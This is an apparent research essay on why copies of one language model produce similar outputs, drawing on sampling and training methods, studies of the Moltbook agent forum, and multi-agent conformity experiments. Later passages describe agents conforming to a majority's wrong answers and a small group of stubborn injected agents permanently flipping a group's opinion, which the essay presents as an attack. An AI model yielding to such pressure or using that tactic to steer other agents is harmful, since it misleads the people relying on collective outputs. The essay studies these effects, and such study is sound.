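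Asking a model to choose at random may not work. According to *String Seed of Thought* (2025), models often struggle to select answers from a specified distribution even when they can describe it accurately. One corrective prompt in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tells the model that it chose the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. *String Seed of Thought* tries to solve the problem by using a random string as the source of randomness.

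Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling also gave more varied writing than a request for a plain list of answers. But part of its advantage over direct requests may come from asking for many answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that request different numbers of answers at a time, without probabilities, and found that asking for all the answers in one prompt gave the most varied set.

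### Temperature

Copies of a model give the same output less often at a higher sampling temperature, but no copy becomes consistently different from the others, so two agents that disagree once may agree the next time.

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) reports that raising the temperature increases diversity but sharply lowers quality. However, it defines quality as the average log-probability that the model assigns to the text, and sampling less likely tokens lowers this almost by definition, so readers might notice a smaller decline.

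The paper proposes generating a pool of candidates at the normal temperature and then choosing a set of them that differ from each other. One version gained diversity with almost no loss of quality. The method would suit an owner who runs many agents and can assign a different candidate to each. Agents with separate owners would need a way to coordinate their choices.

### A different underlying model

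Changing the model changes the prior. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the two Claude agents wrote the longest texts of the agents with the default persona, and the Sonnet and GPT agents never left Moltbook's general community. With only one agent per model, it isn't clear which of these habits come from the models. The Sonnet and GPT agents also replied to each other, so the agents weren't fully isolated.

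Switching models may replace one stock answer with another. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) notes that Google's Gemma models favour the name Elara for story characters, while other models favour Elias. It also reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's habit of writing about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A forum that mixes such models will have several stock names instead of one, but copies of the same model will keep repeating the same name.

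Liu and colleagues measured how much a second model adds when someone wants many different answers. They allowed 50 answers per request, added up the quality scores of the distinct ones, and divided by the highest total 50 answers could reach. On 1,000 requests from real users, the best single model scored 23.8%. Taking 25 answers from each of the two best models raised the score only to 25.6%, and on a smaller set of requests it lowered the score from 47.0% to 45.6%.

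Choosing the right model for each request would help more. None of the 18 models gave the most diverse answers to every request, and picking the best one each time with hindsight would have scored 33.0% on the real requests. A program trained to predict the best model reached 26.3%. These scores describe the answers one user could collect, so they don't measure how often agents' answers match. But they suggest that an owner can't get much variety just by adding a second model that does well on average.

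### Training for variety

Developers can also change the goal of post-training. Earlier, a model that could answer "oak" for a reward of 1.0 or "hornbeam" for 0.8 did best by answering "oak" every time. Suppose the developer adds a bonus of λ times the chance that two of the model's answers differ. If p is the probability of "oak", the goal becomes

0.8 + 0.2p + λ × 2p(1 − p)

When λ is at least 0.1, this is highest at p = 0.5 + 0.05/λ. With λ = 0.2, the model should answer "oak" 75% of the time, and two copies give the same answer 62.5% of the time. With λ = 0.1 or less, the model should still always answer "oak". A bonus that is too large would favour variety even when the extra answers are poor.

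Existing methods therefore try to reward variety and quality together, and *String Seed of Thought* describes several of them. DARLING adds a learned measure of diversity to the reward in reinforcement learning. DivPO changes preference tuning to favour answers that are rare but good. Another approach separates the bonus for varied output from the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so developers can adjust them independently.

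Other methods let someone control how varied a model's answers are after training. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to produce varied answers on demand and reports that this preserves diversity during later reinforcement learning on maths and code. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with explicit markers for different kinds of answer. Giving each agent on a forum its own marker, rather than the same one, could create lasting differences between copies of the model.

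Developers can also undo part of post-training in open models. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaces some of a post-trained model's layers, the successive stages of its computation, with those of the pretrained model. Of the methods compared across three model families, this one gave the most varied answers while keeping a high share of them correct. Correctness matters here because some of the variety that post-training removes consists of mistakes. Restoring the same number of the earliest or latest layers worked less well. When the method was combined with verbalized sampling, the restored models still gave the most varied answers.

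### Different words or different points

Suppose two copies of the model, one with the Oracle persona and one with the Explainer persona, comment on a post about memory. Oracle writes, "The file remembers. I do not." Explainer writes, "People often ask whether I remember earlier conversations. I don't. Each session starts with no memory, so I read a file of notes saved in an earlier one."

One comment is cryptic and has 6 words, while the other is friendly and has 39. A reader might not guess that they came from the same model, but the main point of both is that the agent's memory is in a file and not in the agent.

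If one word in Oracle's comment were changed so that it read, "The owner remembers. I do not," its length and tone would stay the same, but it would make a different claim about where the memory is. Counts of words, questions and phrases of disagreement would miss this change, although they would detect the difference between Oracle's original comment and Explainer's. An embedding might even place Oracle's two versions closer together than Oracle's original and Explainer's comment, which make the same point.

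## How much of the sameness on agent forums comes from shared models?

It is hard to tell how much of the sameness on a public forum comes from shared models, because agents read each other's posts, owners can tell them what to write, and outsiders can't see their files or models. Most of the evidence comes from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents modeled on Reddit, which launched in late January 2026. Meta has since bought it. The studies discussed here cover only its first weeks, so their figures may not fit the forum as it is now.

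### How Moltbook works and who runs its agents

An owner registers an agent by pointing it to an instruction file on Moltbook's website, then confirms ownership, usually by posting on another social network. After that, the agent checks the forum on a schedule, as Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) describe in *Social Simulacra in the Wild*. It can post, comment, vote and follow other agents without its owner approving each action.

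Agents mostly respond to whatever is new. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that 85.9% of first contacts between two agents were comments on posts with fewer than ten upvotes. Agents that check the forum at about the same time therefore see much of the same content.

Activity rose and fell quickly. Dube and colleagues counted 12,029 active agents at the peak on 31 January and 44,566 posts at the peak on 7 February. Both had fallen well below their peaks by 18 February, when the data end. The most active 1% of agents produced 76% of all posts and comments.

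Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but researchers at the security company Wiz found its database unprotected and traced those agents to about 17,000 human accounts, as Li recounts. An owner with dozens of agents probably runs them on the same model with similar files, so there are far fewer independent choices of model than agents.

None of these studies has data on which model each account ran on. Goyal and colleagues describe the population as a mixture of models, but they had no information on any agent's model or instructions. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) contains one small, accidental piece of direct evidence. It reports 572 strings on the forum that looked like API keys, the passwords that give software access to a service. One had the format of a key for Anthropic's models, which suggests that one of the 27,269 agents used Claude.

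The match rates that Ballestero and colleagues measured on simple open questions give a rough idea of how much the mix of models could matter. At those rates, isolated agents on a forum would match 58% of the time if they all ran on one model, 41% if five models had equal shares, and 37% if no two agents shared a model. Most of the agreement would remain even without shared models. The real rates are probably lower, because agents on a forum have different files.

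### Five explanations for a lobster religion

Moltbook's best-known invention is Crustafarianism, a religion about lobsters. Zhang and colleagues report that it treats consciousness as a kind of molting and has five tenets, a lobster god called Lorb, and a doctrine that memory survives through backups of SOUL.md. Its community was small, with 153 posts and 51 subscribers on a forum that had 137,485 posts at the time. Zhang and colleagues say the religion emerged spontaneously, but add that the agents may only be reproducing patterns from their training data.

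At least five explanations are possible, and several could apply to the same post.

| Explanation | What happens | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared prior | Agents invent similar religions on their own | Ask isolated copies with neutral files |
| Shared default files | Agents build on the same lines about claws, molting or memory | Remove those lines |
| Verbatim templates | Many accounts publish the same text | Search for duplicates |
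| Human direction | Owners tell their agents to write about it | Read the owners' instructions |
| Influence | Agents take up the religion after reading about it | Hide the earlier posts |

The lobster theme has an obvious common source in the names Moltbook and OpenClaw, which refer to molting and claws. The doctrine about backups fits the default persona file, where agents read that their files are their memory. Many agents could have arrived at either idea separately.

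Models repeatedly choose the word "serendipity" without any contact, even though the choice seems arbitrary. A shared prior could therefore also explain a god called Lorb, although such an arbitrary-seeming name is harder to explain this way. To rule out a shared prior, someone would have to ask isolated copies to invent a lobster religion and count how often they produce the same names.

The first post about the religion, on 29 January, said that the "Church of Molt" was open and that 63 seats for prophets remained. Other agents could read the post and join, and owners could read it and tell their agents to join. So the religion's name and vocabulary probably spread from that post, whoever wrote it.

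### Text copied word for word

Verbatim copying is the easiest explanation to check. For *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) collected about 129,000 posts and comments from Moltbook's first three and a half days and found that 34.1% were exact duplicates. Several of the most common duplicates promoted cryptocurrencies. Holtz attributes 16.1% of all messages to seven templates, but the counts listed for them add up to only about 7.5%.

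Isolated copies of a model would rarely produce the same long message by chance. Suppose a message has 30 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9. The model then writes it exactly 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), and two copies both write it less than 0.2% of the time. Agents replying to different posts would match even less often. Most long duplicates must therefore come from scripts, from owners with many accounts, or from agents that repeat text they have read.

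In one case, Zhang and colleagues found the same command for creating a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times under 136 names. They also found that 13.7% of agents showed signs of coordination, such as numbered names, simultaneous activity or duplicate text.

Removing duplicates doesn't remove all such campaigns. In Li's initial data, four accounts wrote about a third of all comments, nearly all of them on one day. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. But each account's comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, so a search for repeated text would have missed much of the campaign.

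The remaining messages had few words in common. Holtz measured this with Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two messages share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Pairs averaged 0.041, and only 0.2% scored above 0.5. Holtz concludes that agents copied templates exactly and rarely adapted them.

This rules out widespread light paraphrasing, but agents may still have made the same points in different words. Oracle's and Explainer's comments about the memory file make the same main point but share only 2 of their 29 distinct words, for a score of 0.07. A low average is also to be expected when posts cover many subjects, and there is no comparison with people or isolated agents to show whether 0.041 is unusually low.

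### Human direction

OpenClaw wakes agents at regular intervals, so Li reasoned that an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, while one whose owner prompts it at odd moments should post irregularly. Li measured irregularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours scores 0.18. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores 1.3.

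Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classifies 15.3% as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1.0). The first accounts to post about Crustafarianism, consciousness and cryptocurrency all had irregular timing. Li concludes that people were behind most of the stories that made Moltbook famous.

Irregular timing is weak evidence of human influence because agents decide at each check whether to post. An agent that posts at random on a quarter of its checks would score 0.87 without any human involvement. A single interruption can have an even larger effect. An agent with ten gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours scores 1.5. A security breach took Moltbook offline for 44 hours by Li's count, although the start and end times in the paper are 68 hours apart. Unless Li excluded that gap, some agents that otherwise post at perfectly regular intervals would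 count as human-influenced. The method can also miss human influence, because a person can schedule posts at regular intervals.

Li could not test the method on accounts with a known degree of human involvement, and relied mainly on what happened after the shutdown, when every owner had to reconnect their agents. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, and takes this to mean that human-operated agents returned first. But elsewhere Li explains a high share of autonomous agents in the days after the restart by saying that they resumed before owners re-engaged. These explanations can't both be right, so the shutdown does little to support the classification.

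The religion also became rarer after the restart, falling from 0.51% of content to 0.18%. Li interprets this as a sign that it had depended on human effort. But references to "my human" also fell, from 17.2% to 4.4%, and Li attributes that phrase mainly to Moltbook's own instruction file, which suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". So a decline doesn't prove that owners had been prompting their agents. The novelty may instead have worn off, and tens of thousands of new agents had arrived with other interests.

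The phrase "my human", which Holtz found about 94 times per thousand messages, is a good example of the effect of a common input. An agent that follows a suggestion about "your human" will naturally write "my human", regardless of its model or what other agents have written.

Zhang and colleagues found that activity on Moltbook peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, and they take this to mean that people ran most agents interactively. But agents on computers that their owners switch off at night would show the same daily pattern.

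### Looking for influence over time

If agents influence each other, their writing should become more alike as they interact. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, first looked for this across the whole forum by averaging the embeddings of each day's posts and comparing the averages. After the first few days, the averages were almost identical, with similarities close to 1, although individual posts remained quite different from one another.

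The similarity of the averages may be almost entirely a matter of arithmetic. For embeddings of length 1, if any two posts have an average similarity of s and each day has n posts, the similarity of two days' averages is about

s / [s + (1 − s)/n]

because averaging cancels out what is peculiar to each post. With s = 0.1, this is 0.53 for 10 posts a day, 0.92 for 100 and 0.999 for 10,000. Moltbook went from one post on 27 January to about 7,400 on 30 January, so the daily averages would have become more similar even if no agent had changed how it wrote.

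Li and colleagues found that the average similarity between individual posts stayed low and fairly constant. They also measured each post's similarity to the ten most similar posts from the same day. This rose for about three days, as expected when a growing forum gives each post more possible neighbours, and then levelled off. New words and phrases kept appearing while others disappeared. The posts showed no sign of the progressive convergence that strong mutual influence should produce.

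However, this result is about change over time, and agents can be alike from the start. If isolated copies would match 58% of the time, and agents on a forum match 58% of the time in both the first and third weeks, the forum agents haven't converged, but they are still very similar.

Li and colleagues then tested whether commenting on a post changed what an agent wrote afterwards. For each comment, they took the same fixed number of the agent's posts from before and after it (such as 20 each). They measured how similar each group was to the post the agent had commented on and subtracted the earlier similarity from the later one. A positive difference means the agent's writing became more similar to that post.

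A positive difference could also arise without influence. If a big news story breaks, many agents start writing about it, and an agent that comments on a post about the story will move closer to that post along with everyone else. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with random same-day posts that the agent hadn't commented on. A forum-wide change of subject should bring the agent closer to these posts too, whereas the influence of a particular post should bring it closer only to the one it commented on.

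The differences were centred on zero and largely overlapped with those for the random posts. Li and colleagues conclude that agents interact without influencing one another.

The control works well for forum-wide trends, but the test could miss several kinds of influence. An agent reads many posts without commenting on them, so the random posts may include some that it also read. A brief effect would be hard to see. If an agent's posts normally have a similarity of 0.1 to the post it commented on, and one of the next 20 returns to that subject with a similarity of 0.7, the average rises by only 0.03. The test also excludes influence on the comment itself, and it leaves out agents that post only a few times because it requires posts before and after the comment.

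A weak lasting effect would be no surprise, since a post normally stays in an agent's input for only one cycle.

Upvotes had no visible effect either. Li and colleagues split each agent's posts into consecutive groups (of ten, for example) and tested whether the next group moved towards the most upvoted posts and away from the least upvoted. Randomly shuffling the scores barely changed the results. This is another reason to doubt that the drift in *MoltNet* was a response to rewards.

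### Similar before they met

Agents that interact may be alike because similar agents seek each other out, which sociologists call homophily. Hashemi and Macy (2026) examined this in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, which looks at Chirper.ai, an older social network for agents. They collected 7 million posts by 32,000 agents between April 2023 and May 2024. The agents choose their own actions, including whom to follow, and most have a backstory that works like a persona file.

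Agents were 1.91 times more likely to follow agents whose posts were similar to their own at the time the connection formed. At least some of the similarity between connected agents therefore existed before they connected, so finding that they write alike in the finished network doesn't by itself show that they influenced each other.

But agents also became more alike after they connected. Their similarity rose about sixfold over a year, including among 4,805 agents that had no backstory. Hashemi and Macy consider this consistent with social influence. That seems to conflict with the results from Moltbook, but both findings could be right, since following an account for a year provides far more exposure than commenting on one post, and Chirper.ai agents have a memory of their past actions.

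The rise may also have other causes. If Chirper.ai changed its underlying model, even agents that had never interacted could have become more alike, so a natural comparison is with pairs that didn't follow each other. Averaging could also contribute, because Hashemi and Macy represent each agent by the average embedding of its posts. If that average includes everything the agent has written so far, the formula for Moltbook's daily averages applies here too. With an average similarity of 0.1 between any two posts on the platform, two agents would have a similarity of 0.1 after one post each and 0.6 after 14, a sixfold rise without influence.

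### Communities that are hard to tell apart

Goyal and colleagues compared Moltbook with Reddit using five communities that have the same names on both sites and cover consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and personal confessions. A classifier that predicted each text's community from its words was right 60.3% of the time for Moltbook and 74.1% for Reddit, compared with 20% for random guessing.

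Goyal and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent sameness came from the same agents posting in several communities. They found that 33.8% of the agents had posted in at least two of the five communities, compared with 0.5% of the Reddit users. When they kept only authors who had posted in one community, accuracy rose to 80.2% on Moltbook and stayed at 73.5% on Reddit. If shared models explained the gap by making all agents write alike, the communities would still have sounded the same after this restriction.

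Agents that post in only one community may differ in other ways, for instance because their owners gave them a specialised persona, so the comparison doesn't prove that overlapping authors caused the whole gap. It also measures only how much the communities differ from each other. If a thousand agents wrote nearly identical posts about trading and another thousand wrote nearly identical posts about philosophy, the classifier would be right almost every time, so the 80.2% is compatible with a great deal of sameness inside each community.

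Individual agents were easier to recognise than people. With ten texts from each of 50 authors, a classifier named the right author 80.0% of the time on Moltbook and 30.4% on Reddit. But these authors were among the most prolific, and they may have included unusual personas and accounts that post from templates. When Goyal and colleagues plotted the style of all authors with at least five texts, most agents formed a tight cluster and a few were far outside it. A classifier can easily identify the outliers. The tight cluster could reflect shared models, shared default files or both.

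In the confessions community, agents used important words such as "anxiety" and "grief" in more similar contexts than Reddit users did, but in philosophy the Reddit users were more uniform. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the agents varied their philosophical writing without settling on stable positions.

### A feed that experimenters could remove

Nobody can test what the agents on Moltbook would write if they couldn't read each other's posts. Usman and Williamson ran such a test on a simulated platform in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (August 2026). Each trial had twelve agents running on the same small open model, with personas drawn from a pool of 24. Over six rounds, the agents wrote short posts about a policy question, such as whether platforms should label AI-generated content.

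Agents in both conditions voted on each other's posts. In the control condition, an agent saw the topic and its own persona when it wrote, but no posts by others. In the feed condition, from the second round on, it also saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by the agents' likes. The control therefore shows how similar the posts of copies with different personas are when they write about the same topic without others' posts in their input.

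Usman and Williamson compared the words in the agents' final posts using TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that appear often in a text but in few other texts. Two posts have a cosine similarity of 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they share no words.

| | Four smaller models | Three larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in similarity from the feed | 0.0082 | 0.0109 |
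| 95% interval | 0.0043 to 0.0121 | 0.0069 to 0.0151 |
| Groups of matched trials | 64 | 48 |

The increase is small but unlikely to be due to chance. It appeared in six of the seven models and on all four topics. The agents' word choices became more alike, but their opinions may not have. The experiment can't separate the effect of reading other posts from the effect of ranking them by likes.

Comparing the feed's effect with the models' requires knowing the similarity in the control condition, but the paper reports only the difference between the conditions. The feed increased similarity by about 8% if the isolated agents' posts had a similarity of 0.10, but by less than 3% if they had a similarity of 0.30. Usman and Williamson have published all the posts, so anyone could calculate the control condition's similarity.

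That number wouldn't isolate the effect of a shared model, because posts on the same topic share words whoever writes them. A researcher could get a better estimate from the published posts by comparing how similar isolated posts on the same topic are when they come from copies of one model and when they come from different models. If the personas were comparable, the difference would show how much of the similarity comes from sharing a model.

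The experiment suggests that reading a feed for six rounds does little to make agents' wording more similar. Influence could be stronger on Moltbook because its agents can save what they read to memory and can run for weeks, or weaker because they have many subjects to choose from and receive thousands of tokens of other input.

### The missing comparison with isolated agents

Shared files, templates and human direction can produce the same posts on Moltbook, so agents' models aren't necessarily what makes them alike, even if the agents have almost no lasting influence on each other. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent's course may be a property of its "underlying model or initial prompt", but they had data on neither. If the prompt is responsible, owners can change it by editing a file, but that wouldn't remove a prior the agents share through their model.

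A direct test would run the same agents, with the same models, files and instructions, both on the forum and in isolation. Goyal and colleagues note that they didn't collect even a simpler baseline of posts from an ordinary prompted model. Wilson and colleagues knew the files and models of the agents they put on Moltbook, so someone could repeat their experiment without the live forum.

Isolated agents would still need something to read, because an agent with an empty feed has a different task. The experimenter could give each agent its own selection of posts written by people before Moltbook existed. No agent would then see another's output, and the agents would no longer share a feed. Running them again without the shared default lines, and then on a mixture of models, would show how much the default lines and the shared model each contribute to the sameness.

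Suppose 30% of agents on the live forum write about losing their memory in a given week, and 27% do when run in isolation with the same files. Removing the default lines about memory lowers the share to 12%, and also running the agents on several different models lowers it to 11%. In this invented example, contact and the different reading material together account for 3 points, the default lines for 15, and the use of a single model for 1. The remaining 11% could come from habits that the different models share, or from files that the experimenter didn't change.

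How much each cause contributes can depend on the order in which the experimenter removes the causes. A line in the default file about waking up fresh may produce laments only in a model that already tends to write them. Changing the model first would then remove many of the laments that this calculation attributes to the file. A complete test would therefore need all eight combinations of live or isolated agents, default or edited files, and one model or several. Thirteen agents would be far too few, because reliably detecting a difference between 30% and 27% takes about 3,500 agents in each condition.

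## Can one isolated model predict what a population will do?

A model's prior is enough to predict how many isolated copies will give each answer, but it may not be enough once the copies can see each other's answers, because each copy may respond to the others.

Copies of a model share this prior and a reaction rule, which is how their answers change when they see what others chose. Only the prior matters in games without communication, but both matter on a forum. A researcher can measure both with a single agent by putting made-up choices by other agents into its prompt.

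### How a small leaning becomes near-unanimity

Suppose agents choose A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time when they are alone. In each later round, every agent looks at three others at random and adopts the option that most of them hold. If a share p of a large group holds A, the share in the next round is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three hold A, and the second is the chance that exactly two do. Although no agent ever has more than a slight preference for A, the share of A rises from 55% to 57%, 61%, 66%, 74%, 83%, 92% and 98%, and passes 99.9% in the eighth round.

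The rule favours neither option, so B would win if it started ahead, which often happens by chance in small groups. If every agent first chooses A with probability 0.55, A starts with a majority in 57% of groups of three, 84% of groups of 101 and 99.9% of groups of 1,001. Larger groups are therefore more predictable, even though the individual agents are the same.

### Preferences that interaction creates or reverses

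*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a naming game. In each turn, two randomly selected agents each choose one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and its prompt doesn't mention a wider group.

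They tested GPT-4o, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 and QwQ-32B (a Qwen model) on eleven word pairs. Each group had between two and about 10,000 agents, all running on the same model. Querying a model for every move would have been too expensive, so they recorded the probability of each word for each possible memory (1,365, including the empty one) and had the simulated agents draw words from this table. Groups that queried the models directly behaved similarly.

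In groups of 24, interaction strengthened the models' existing preference for "Mexican" over "American" and created a preference for "African" over "White" that single agents did not have. It also reversed Llama's preference for "straight" over "gay", so that groups usually settled on "gay".

The example with three neighbours explains only the strengthening. A preference can appear from nothing, or reverse, if the reaction rule treats the two words differently. Suppose that after a mismatch, agents that chose B switch to A half of the time, but agents that chose A switch to B only 30% of the time. If each agent meets one partner per round, the share of A grows each round by

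p(1 − p) × (0.5 − 0.3)

This is positive whenever both words are in use. In a large group that starts evenly split, 55% of the agents use A after one round, and eventually nearly all do. If 55% of the agents start with B, A still catches up after about two rounds and passes 90% after twelve, so predicting the winner from the agents' first choices alone would give the wrong answer.

Group size affects how much the first choices matter. In a small group, a few early matches can settle the outcome before a steady bias towards one word takes effect. Llama groups reversed their preference for "straight" only when they had at least six agents, so a trial with four would have given the wrong prediction for larger groups. GPT-4o groups settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000.

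Groups running on different models also behaved differently in ways that single agents' preferences didn't predict. Single agents on all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his". Large Llama groups sometimes never settled on either word, for instance when choosing between "old" and "young".

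An agent's first choice is therefore a poor guide to the group, but the full table of 1,365 responses, which also comes from a single model given invented histories in its prompt, predicts the group well. Flint and colleagues chose word pairs known to be sensitive to bias, so reversals may be less common with ordinary words. When agents also gave short reasons for their choices, group preferences still appeared and grew with the size of the group, but further tests are needed to show whether reversals also occur.

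### Majority force

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, tested how agents react to each other's choices, with the agents' shared opinion largely removed. They first assigned half of the agents to each of two meaningless options, labelled "k" and "z". At each step, the software picked an agent at random, listed the other agents' current choices, and asked which option the agent wanted to support. The agents had no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to agree. Models often slightly prefer one label, so the software randomly swapped the labels between steps to keep that preference from favouring either option.

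If N₊ of the N agents support the first option and N₋ support the second, the balance of opinion is m = (N₊ − N₋)/N. It is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 when everyone agrees. The probability that the next agent supports the first option is approximately

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is the majority force, which measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and at very high β it almost always picks the more popular option. Of the ten models, from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, only GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't fit this curve.

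Suppose 60% of a group supports the first option, so m = 0.2. With β = 0.5, the next agent picks that option 55% of the time, which is below its current share, so the majority tends to shrink. With β = 2, the agent picks it 69% of the time, so the majority tends to grow. For small majorities, P(m) is about ½ + βm/2, while the option's current share is ½ + m/2, so the majority tends to grow if β is greater than 1 and shrink if β is less than 1.

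Complete agreement requires a stronger force. When everyone else agrees, an agent with β = 2 still picks the other option 1.8% of the time, so a group of 50 has about one dissenter and a group of 1,000 has about 18. The expected number of dissenters in a group of N is roughly N × e^(−2β), which drops below one when β exceeds ½ ln N. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of random fluctuations. They calculate that below this threshold, the time a group needs to reach complete agreement grows exponentially with its size.

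*AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, published in a journal in 2026, reports that in groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached complete agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. The largest group that could agree in a reasonable time had about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold for such agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. These models are from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-4 Turbo's time to agree at 1,000 agents comes from a single run.

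These limits exist because β falls as the group grows, but the reason for the fall is disputed. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeats the measurement on six models with the same prompt and finds the same curve, but attributes the falling β to the way models read long lists. If an agent can't tell that a list of 500 names is split 60/40, it will choose almost at random however willing it is to follow a majority. De Marzo and colleagues had considered this explanation, but found no major drop in performance on simple counting tasks as lists got longer, so they attribute the decline to the social part of the prompt. An easy test would be to replace the list with two totals. If β then stopped falling, larger groups could agree, and the limit would come more from how a forum displays choices than from the agents.

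### Agreement on an option that the agents disfavour

Real choices usually involve an opinion as well. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, add it to the equation as a bias h:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

A positive h favours the first option, and a negative h favours the second. The equation separates the two things that copies share, their opinion (h) and how strongly they react to others (β).

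With β = 2 and h = 0.05, an agent that sees an even split picks the first option 55% of the time. A large group that starts evenly split settles with about 98% of agents choosing that option. But if a little more than 55% of the agents start with the second option, the group settles at about 97% for the second, even though each agent would favour the first if it saw an even split. The outcome therefore depends on the group's history as well as on h and β.

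De Marzo and colleagues ran groups of 50 agents on nine models with 100 pairs of opinions. For the pair "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups running on Gemma 3 27B always moved to gender self-identification from an even start, but nearly all stayed with biological sex classification when 90% of the agents started with it. Groups running on Llama 3.1 8B always returned to gender self-identification. For "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the Gemma groups returned to renewable energy from every starting point. The values of β and h measured for each model and pair largely predicted which groups would stay on the disfavoured option.

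Temporary pressure can have a lasting effect in such groups. When the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a Gemma group of 50, the group switched to biological sex classification and stayed there after the 35 left. The added agents made up 41% of the enlarged group, although De Marzo and colleagues describe the number needed for such attacks as small. On renewable energy, even 225 added agents had no lasting effect.

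An agent may also follow others on a question with a right answer. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes a follow-up in which models judged simple images, such as which of two lines matched a third in length. The models were always right when they answered alone. They began to give the wrong answer when told that a group of other participants had chosen it, and did so more readily when those participants were described as scientists or judges than as children or chatbots. Testing the models only in isolation would not have revealed this weakness.

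### Predicting what spreads on a network

In all of these experiments, an agent could see or meet any other agent, but on a social network, agents follow different numbers of accounts. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post. Two of the four posts they tested were about migration, one was about defunding the police and one was about gun rights. They used three types of network. Two had random contacts, with an average of two per agent in one and five in the other. In the third, most agents had three to five contacts and a few had many more, up to 155.

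All the agents ran on one small open model, Mistral 7B. Each agent's prompt contained the post and how many of the agent's contacts had shared it, such as 2 out of 10, and the agent answered yes or no to sharing it too. If it declined, it decided again whenever more of its contacts shared the post.

Baumann and Starnini first measured the reaction rule by asking a single agent the same question 200 times for each combination of contacts and sharers, which took about two million queries per post. The proportion of contacts that had shared the post wasn't enough to predict the answer. An agent shared it at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. The prompt gave totals rather than a list, so the number of contacts can matter even when there is no list to misread.

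They then replaced each query to the model with a random draw from the measured probabilities. These simple simulations closely matched the full ones, including in how many initial sharers a post needed to spread through most of the network. Two of the posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

The match is almost guaranteed, as Baumann and Starnini acknowledge. Their agents had no memory and received only the post and two numbers, so the measurements included everything that could affect a decision. It is more informative that the predictions failed badly when they left out the number of contacts. With one average response for each proportion of sharers, the predicted final reach of a post was off by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points on the network with a few highly connected agents. For three of the posts, averaging overestimated how easily the post would spread on every network.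 For the gun-rights post on the sparsest network, it failed to predict a large cascade, because agents with few contacts were unusually ready to share that post after a single contact had.

Repeated exposure also makes a single answer misleading. If an agent shares with probability 0.1 when one contact has shared, 0.2 when a second has and 0.3 when a third has, the chance that it has shared by then is

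1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50

Half of such agents end up sharing the post, even though each is at most 30% likely to share it at any one decision.

An agent on a real forum would need a much larger table, because its response could also depend on its persona, its memory, the wording of the comments it reads and who wrote them. There are far too many combinations of these to measure each one. Baumann and Starnini suggest adding such factors one at a time until the predictions match the full simulation.

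### Conversations that narrow

Agents that write freely can differ in many more ways than agents that choose between two options. In the feed experiment, for instance, reading others' posts made copies' wording only slightly more alike over six rounds. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studied much longer conversations, in which three copies of a model talked for 1,000 rounds with no topic, task or outside information. It ran three such conversations with each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

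They computed an embedding for every ten rounds of conversation and measured its distance from the embedding of the first ten. Over the last 500 rounds the distance averaged only 0.192, although the agents kept using new words. Human discussions on Reddit, matched by topic and length to model conversations, moved further from their starting point, by 0.140 on the same scale. Separate conversations between copies of the same model also stayed fairly similar to each other, as a shared prior would produce.

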